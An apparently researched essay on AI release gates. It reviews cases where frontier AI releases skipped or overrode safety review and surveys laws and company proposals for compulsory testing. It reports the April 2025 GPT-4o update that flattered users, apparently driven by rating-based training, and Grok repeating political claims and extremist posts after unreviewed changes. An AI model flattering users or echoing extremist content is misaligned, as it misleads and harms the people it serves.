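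- **Fitting intentions:** she understands which risk she is supposed to check and is prepared to check it.

At the shop, causal power is the easiest condition to test. The head of customer service rejects a test release, and the tester sees whether it goes out anyway. For the last condition, Jarmak suggests asking the reviewer which risk she thinks she is checking and comparing her answer with what the gate does. The head of customer service and an engineer can both approve a release in good faith, each believing the other has tested it for fraud, when neither has.

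Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence on human gates is weak and rates none of her sources on them as strong. Nobody has shown that the four conditions are a reliable test in general. Her other main source is a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required. Jarmak cautions against applying that conclusion directly to software, where a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the release. She therefore expects each company to show that its own gate works.

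The nightly test can stop working for the same reasons as the gate. It needs an alarm that sounds when no result arrives, as well as when a test release gets through. If a test release gets through, the shop should close the gate and check every release since the gate last blocked one, because any of them could have reached customers without a valid approval.

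## AI releases that went ahead without an effective review

A release gate can pass every technical test and still have no effect on a release that nobody submits to it. An executive may decide that a model needs no review, or a partner company may start its own trial. Reviewers may also find a problem and be overruled. All three happened at leading AI companies between 2022 and 2025, and the evidence ranges from sworn testimony to the companies' apologies.

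### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before users got them. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

In 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on users of its Bing search engine in India. The New York Times reported the tests in June 2024, drawing on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version, and said that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

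*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the directors about the unapproved test. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but that one director, Helen Toner, later learned it had approved only one.

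Those accounts were unsworn, but sworn evidence came in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in California. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified in a video deposition that she had learned that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. That report doesn't mention India, but the description fits the Bing trials.

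The trials put a new model in front of ordinary Bing users, so they were a release, however small, even if Microsoft thought of them as an experiment. The later approval doesn't make up for the lack of approval beforehand. Once a trial has ended without visible harm, refusing it achieves nothing, so a reviewer has little reason to examine it closely.

The dispute over the three enhancements would have been easier to avoid if the committee had stored a signed record of each decision, because the directors could have read the records instead of relying on Altman's summary.

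### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer inputs. Toner testified that it came out without a review by the Deployment Safety Board and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman said the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

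These claims don't all have the same standing:

| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft released a GPT-4 version without the safety board's approval. | Toner | Sworn, but she learned of it from others |
| The test took place in India. | Kokotajlo and Hagey, with Microsoft's later confirmation | Unsworn |
| Only one of three enhancements had approval. | Hagey | Unsworn |
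| GPT-4 Turbo had no review, and Altman told the directors it needed none. | Toner | Sworn |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review. | Murati | Sworn, about her own conversation with him |
| Altman falsely told others that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. | Musk's lawyer | A premise in a question to an expert, not testimony |

The last row comes from the questioning of David Schizer, a specialist in non-profit governance hired by Musk's side. According to Piedmont Exedra, he answered that if the question's premise was true, directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning applies to release gates generally, because a company that excuses every skipped review after a harmless release won't find out that it needed the review until a release does harm.

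The witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman. Toner had voted to dismiss him in November 2023, and Murati and Musk now run competing companies. But Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), so her account is less likely to come from an old grudge. According to the summary of Toner's evidence in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she also said that the directors had been worried less about ChatGPT's safety than about Altman's leadership. The missing review was therefore part of a wider dispute about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them.

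The testimony is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was released without the safety board's review and that Altman considered the review unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that the rules required one. GPT-4 had already been reviewed, and someone could have argued in good faith that Turbo was a cheaper version of the same model. This is the same as the appliance shop's "maintenance" argument, and whether a review was required depends on who has the authority to classify the release.

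The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict didn't settle the matter because the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. An independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's dismissal might have clarified what the safety board's rules required, but it ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew, which cited reporting by The New Yorker.

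OpenAI has since changed who supervises its releases. In September 2024 it announced a safety committee of its directors, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it the power to delay a release. Altman had led the committee's previous version, and Fortune (2024) suggests that he was removed to address worries about conflicts of interest. Toner testified that the joint board's procedures had also become "less slapdash" while she was a director, but she still considered the board fragile at the time of her deposition.

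### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

This update did go through a review, which OpenAI described in unusual detail in a post on 2 May. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and safety. Experienced testers talked with it, and a small group of users tried it in an A/B test while others kept the old version. The automated scores looked good, and the users seemed to like it.

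Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing that risk for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI released the model because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

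The numbers were also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and it suspected that this had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users often like agreement, so a flattering model can do well in a test of whether users like it. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its new assistant by customer ratings, because an assistant that granted every refund would probably get the best score.

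The testers' unease deserved more weight than it got, even though it was vague. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault in how the model behaves, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those but also about 10% of sound updates. Then:

P(fault, given unease) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

On these invented figures, a warning would raise the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 24%, even though about three in four warnings would be false alarms. Favourable user ratings would lower that chance only if faulty updates tended to get worse ratings, and an update that makes the model flatter users may not. The sensible response would therefore have been to spend a few days finding out what the testers had noticed.

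OpenAI promised that its safety review would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. The company also planned tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

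Under the new rule, an unexplained concern can hold a release until somebody resolves it, which moves the burden of proof from the testers to the people who want to launch. In September 2026, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model's obedience and honesty. That decision is consistent with the rule, although the company still decides for itself whether a concern is serious enough to hold a release.

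### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The change had broken company policy. xAI had a review process for prompt edits, but said that the person had circumvented it. The company named nobody and didn't explain how the circumvention had worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the review was only a convention or whether somebody had enough privileges to get past a technical barrier.

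The May edit to Grok's instructions was the second unapproved change to reach the public in three months. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval. xAI removed the instruction.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It soon published prompts. Publishing them lets outsiders spot a bad instruction but doesn't prevent one, and readers have to trust that the published text is the text in use. The other two controls are harder to verify because xAI has not published an independent check of either.

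On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, separate from the underlying language model. The update had made Grok more likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, and had been active for 16 hours. xAI did not say in its apology whether anyone had reviewed the update.

Even if the new rule on prompt edits was working by then, it may not have covered this fault, which came from a code change. The shop's gate would have the same weakness if it didn't cover the web page for editing the prompt. The update was also live for 16 hours while people shared the posts on X, which is hard to reconcile with effective round-the-clock monitoring.

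Later trouble with Grok has less bearing on the prompt controls. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes Grok's tendency to post racist messages, create nonconsensual images of adults and generate explicit images of children. These failures don't show that anyone bypassed the promised controls, because a product can do all this even when everyone followed the review process, if the reviewers accepted the risk or never asked about it.

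### Gemini 2.5 Pro and late safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model. Developers usually publish a system card or model card with such a release, but Google did not publish one until mid-April, about three weeks later. Critics pointed out that the company had voluntarily promised governments to report publicly on its most powerful models.

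Google said it had not yet published a model card because the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and had asked people to attack it to find faults. She said Google would publish the card when the model became generally available.

This case differs from the others because, on Google's account, the safety work was complete and only the card's publication was late. Nobody outside the company could check that during the three weeks. When the card appeared, it was only a few pages long, and critics complained that it contained little about the tests for dangerous capabilities. Google released more detail later.

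"Experimental" served as a release class with lighter requirements, which can be reasonable for a limited preview. But Google offered the model to paying subscribers and, within days, to users of the free Gemini app. An audience that large fits the production class better.

OpenAI and xAI also released AI systems without publishing a system card or model card at launch. OpenAI gave paying customers its research tool Deep Research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. It published no system card for GPT-4.1, released that April, because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. In each case, the developer decided for itself whether the model needed a card or when to publish it.

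Google has since done better, publishing a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. Timely publication is easier to check than the quality of a review, because anyone can compare the model's release date with the card's publication date.

### What a fail-closed gate would have changed

A technical gate would have made a large difference in some of these cases and none in others.

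| Case | What happened to the review | Effect of a fail-closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Nobody obtained the joint board's approval first. | Would have blocked the trial, if the gate had been part of Microsoft's own release system |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman said that the model needed no review. | Would have held the release until somebody signed an approval or a waiver |
| GPT-4o update | Favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts. | None, because the company had decided to release |
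| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody went around the review. | Would have blocked the edit, unless that person could switch the gate off |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown. The promised controls may not have covered the code change. | Would have helped only if it checked the code as well as the prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public documents came after the release. | Would have delayed the release, if the company had made publication a condition |

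The Grok edit of May 2025 is the clearest case in which a technical gate would have worked. If the server had required a signed approval for the exact text of the system prompt, the employee's edit would not have reached users. A nightly comparison of the running prompt with the approved one would also have found the change, but only after Grok had started posting under the edited prompt.

In the Indian case, the gate would have had to be at Microsoft. OpenAI could refuse to release a model itself, but once Microsoft had a copy, only Microsoft's systems could stop a Bing trial. The two companies could have agreed that Bing's servers would run a new model only with an approval signed by the joint board. Without such a check, a contract would have depended on Microsoft choosing to follow it.

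GPT-4 Turbo is more complicated, because a gate's effect depends on the rule for which models need a review. If the rule had exempted new versions of GPT-4, the gate would have let Turbo through. If the rule had required a review, Altman could still have asked for a waiver, but the gate would have required a signature from whoever granted it. A spoken assurance that the lawyers agree doesn't require one. If the legal department had not agreed, the missing signature would have stopped the release, and Murati would not have had to judge whether to believe Altman.

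A chief executive can probably get past any gate by ordering an engineer to disable it, but the order leaves a log entry and at least one engineer who knows about it. Without a gate, the executive can skip review just by saying in a meeting that it isn't necessary, which leaves no trace. A gate should therefore deter some people, though it won't stop an executive who is sure of being right.

The GPT-4o update needed a better review. It passed every required check that existed, and the people with authority approved its release. A gate could have helped only if OpenAI had treated the testers' unease as an unresolved check, and OpenAI later promised to do roughly that. The gate could then have held the update until somebody recorded why the concern was not serious. But the same people might have recorded a weak reason, such as "users like it", and released the model that afternoon.

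A gate can easily require a company to publish a model card, because a program can check that the document exists. The program can't determine whether a card of a few pages gives outsiders enough to assess the model, so a company that dislikes the delay could pass the check with an almost empty card.

These cases are a biased sample, so they can't show how often AI companies skip or overrule a review. Toner and Murati testified only because Musk sued. Millions of people could see the GPT-4o update and Grok's posts, and anyone can notice a missing model card. A skipped review that led to no visible harm would normally stay private, especially if the model never left the company. Companies also rarely announce the releases they refuse, so the public record leaves out the successes of review.

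A company can measure its own rate more reliably. The appliance shop could list every version of the assistant that served customers in the past year and look for an approval record dated before each one went live. Versions with no record, or only a later one, count as releases without prior approval, like the Indian trial. The shop would have to search for overruled objections separately, because a release like the GPT-4o update would have a valid approval on file.

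## Who can make the review compulsory

Suppose the appliance shop counts the versions that served customers without prior approval and finds three. The owner can tighten the gate, or decide that no harm was done and change nothing. Nobody outside the shop would know. The review is compulsory for the engineers because the owner can discipline them, but nothing makes the owner keep the review in place.

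| Who imposes the review | What they can do if a release skips it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Block the release and discipline staff | Its leaders can change or waive the policy. |
| A customer, by contract | Refuse the new version, claim damages or leave | The contract protects only that customer, usually after the breach. |
| An outside evaluator | Publish what it found | It can't stop a release unless a contract or a law lets it. |
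| A government, by law | Fine the company, forbid the release or order its withdrawal | Much depends on what the law counts as a release. |

The shop is a customer of the company that developed its model. Their contract could require the developer to supply test results and keep the old model running for 90 days after a new one appears, which would give the shop time for its own review. The contract wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the new model to everybody else.

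### What the laws treat as a release

Laws can also be open or closed by default. A default-open law allows a developer to release a system once it has published or filed certain documents, and the authorities can act afterwards. A default-closed law prohibits the release until the developer has met the requirements or an authority has agreed.

| Law or rule | Operative trigger | What counts as release | Default |
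|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified one | Making the model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Open, after publication |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market. For the most capable, notice to the Commission "in any event within two weeks" of meeting the criterion | First supply on the EU market in the course of business, paid or free | Open, with duties |
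| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment "prior to its being placed on the market or put into service" | First supply on the market, or first use for the intended purpose | Closed, though often by self-assessment |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 | AI output that is a "principal basis for decisions or actions" affecting rights or safety | Use by a federal agency | Closed, unless the agency grants a waiver |
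| US medical device rules | Notice "at least 90 days before" marketing begins | Commercial distribution | Closed until the regulator clears the device |

### Publish, then release

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to read the report before the model is released, and the developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time.

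Google explained its missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. That label would not have exempted the release from SB 53, assuming the model was above the law's threshold, because the law's definition of "deploy" depends on whether third parties can use the model.

SB 53 also lets the state enforce a company's own policy. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at the $65 billion annual pace cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

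A company can also write a framework for the state that is less strict than the one it keeps for itself. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that a less scrupulous developer could easily game any required risk report.

New York came closer to a default-closed law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have judged the risk first, but a court could have disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

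In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists Illinois's SB 315 with the other two measures as transparency legislation. He writes that Anthropic supported all three because nobody in 2025 knew the risks well enough to write stricter rules.

The EU requires more than publication. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report incidents, but they don't need permission to release. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Its strongest power is to restrict a model or have it withdrawn after release. The duties mostly don't cover purely internal use.

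### No release until the requirements are met

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before releasing it. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the law, the provider assesses its own system, so the compulsory review is not independent.

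These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

The EU law has its own emergency bypass. A national authority can allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. In urgent cases, the police can start using a system first and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard the results, which gives them a reason not to claim urgency falsely.

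The US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memo requires an agency to test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its effects, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and then had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices in writing if the officer finds that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must track each waiver, reconsider it at least once a year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. These rules are stricter than those most companies apply to their own exceptions. But the officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, and the budget office learns of a waiver only after it is granted.

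American medical device law gives the release decision to an outside regulator. The maker of a typical moderate-risk device must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait until the agency finds the device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The device stays off the market even if the FDA takes longer than 90 days. The default is reversed for a clinical trial of a risky device, which may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. A trial involves fewer patients, who have agreed to take part, and an ethics board oversees it.

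Device makers face the question that Altman and OpenAI's directors faced over GPT-4 Turbo, whether a new version needs a new review. They must notify the FDA again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Because software changes often, Congress in 2022 let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, and changes within the plan need no new submission.

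None of these rules would require the appliance shop to review its assistant. The shop has not trained a frontier model, and handling appliance refunds isn't on the EU's high-risk list. Most companies that release AI products are in the same position, so only the owner or a customer can make a review compulsory.

### The Commerce Department order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating what it called a voluntary programme for testing frontier models. A draft had given the government 90 days to review a model before release. The signed version cut this to 30 after the industry objected, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports.

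That month the Commerce Department also acted on models that had already been released. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. One of the models was Fable 5. The restriction was temporary, but in August the British government was still assessing how losing access to such models would harm the country, Kahn notes.

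The order was a recall and not a release gate, since Anthropic had already launched the models. It worked because Anthropic ran them on its own service and had not published the weights.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the "voluntary" programme had become a licensing system in practice. He cites the action against Fable and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reportedly went to only a small set of American companies at the government's request. He mainly complains that nobody, including the officials, knew the requirements for a licence, so every request for a general release would be refused. The shop's deployment program also refuses when its list of requirements is empty, but someone at the shop can fill in the list the same day.

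The US government restricted a frontier deployment in June, although it had no published standard that a developer could meet beforehand. An October opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, therefore goes too far when it makes the common claim that the United States has no legal authority to halt a dangerous frontier deployment.

### The White House accord

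On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Each company promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the one-page agreement isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

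The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". The accord commits companies to fixing the problems their auditors find, but the reported terms don't require them to do so before release. A company could therefore release a model that its auditor had just reported as seriously faulty without breaking the accord.

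There has been little follow-up. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would work. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) expects renewed efforts in Congress to pass AI safety rules, and possibly a clash with Trump over them.

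### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that had warned about dangers before public launch, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

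Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which examines biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

METR published its findings on the pace of Anthropic's research on 5 November. They came from an earlier project, run from 12 August to 29 October, that an Anthropic co-founder described as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, an estimate that was also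 very uncertain.

The most useful finding for a release gate came from METR's comparison of Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. People who read only the public report could not have discovered this.

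They can't fully check METR's conclusion either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the removed details could help other developers go faster. That danger is real, but the argument also serves Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

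METR has the right to look and to publish, but the terms that Anthropic announced don't include a right to block a release. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner has a regulator's legal powers. METR takes no payment for its work, which helps its independence, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation. thezvi doubts that the access is as close to an employee's as the company promised.

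A company could give its evaluator more power by making the evaluator's signature one of the approvals that its deployment program requires. The evaluator would then share the blame for any bad release it had signed, and might become less willing to criticise that release later.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's June essay proposes compulsory testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A qualified third party would test them for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei's proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the looser phrase "block or deter", which could also cover a large fine after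 release.

OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier. Its blueprint would make evaluation by a federal testing centre compulsory for the most capable models, but the centre's role would be "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). A developer could therefore release a model that did badly in the evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the central difference between the companies.

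Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a third arrangement in July. Developers would fund a standards body under government oversight and at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The gate would not block releases during the voluntary period, and that period has no end date, which is the weakness of any gate in monitor-only mode.

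By 30 November, Amodei had moved his proposed checkpoint to an earlier stage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

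The proposed speed limit is a 60 to 90 day wait before a new model may assist AI research. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter, voluntary version. The speed limit would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants a law because one careless developer can endanger the public even if all the others behave well.

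He also wants any federal law to set only minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. If it did, a developer with an approved system would have less reason to fix a fault it knew about but the official tests had missed.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would prioritize monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

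They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct piece of text a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But it provides little direct evidence of whether a model can break into a computer, and companies that divide text differently would need a common correction before comparing results.

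The proposal improves on OpenAI's June blueprint by putting the burden of proof on the developer and applying before public release. It leaves open who would enforce it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested common limits a week earlier, but he didn't specify the first limit or a date, so they can't yet stop any developer.

### Objections and replies

The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company keeps out rivals through rules that it can afford to follow and they can't. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI* reports that in September OpenAI likewise wanted rules only for the few companies building the most powerful models, and no restriction on open models. Such exemptions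 address the complaint about cost, but they don't stop the largest companies from shaping the tests they must pass. A standards body funded by developers, as Hassabis proposes, is especially exposed to that influence.

Sacks also predicts long queues of models awaiting approval. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and a testing team needs four weeks for each model. That is 120 weeks of work a year, so two teams would fall further behind each year, while three would be busy about 77% of the time. If a legislature made testing compulsory but funded only two teams, it would delay releases without having voted to do so.

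Sacks argues that American developers would have to wait while Chinese developers would not. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because those rules don't delay frontier releases. The disadvantage to American developers also depends on what is delayed. If development continues during a 30-day review, every public release comes 30 days later, but the delay doesn't grow. A ban on using new models for research would cause delays that accumulate, because each model helps to build the next. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A lead of that length allows for a fixed 30-day delay, but less so for delays that accumulate.

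A single authority can fail in ways that would not happen to many companies at the same time. Ball writes that the Trump administration dismissed the new head of its AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and that the centre's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's powerful Mythos Preview model. If the centre's approval had been compulsory, no frontier model could have passed during the stop-work order. A political appointee could also favour one company. Sacks raises a similar concern, arguing that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

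Amodei would confine the power to four risks, add protections against favouritism, and allow several private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. With several evaluators, closing one would hold up fewer releases, but developers may look for the most lenient. A law also has to settle what happens when an authority doesn't reply. The FDA's two defaults suggest one approach: without a reply, a developer could start a small trial that it can reverse, but would still need approval for a general release or to publish the weights.

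Others object that these measures do too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, the evaluators and the power to block. He estimates, though he is very uncertain, that a 60 to 90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. He would prefer a pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

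Lifland also concedes that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to avoid disputes over which releases to block. He still wants the government to decide, because he trusts the companies less to weigh the public's interest against their own. The case for a legal gate depends largely on the government being more trustworthy than the companies, and the June order weakens that case somewhat, because the government restricted a model without defining its concern. A law that named the required evidence, set a deadline for an answer and allowed an appeal would address much of Ball's complaint, though officials would still have to decide the close cases.
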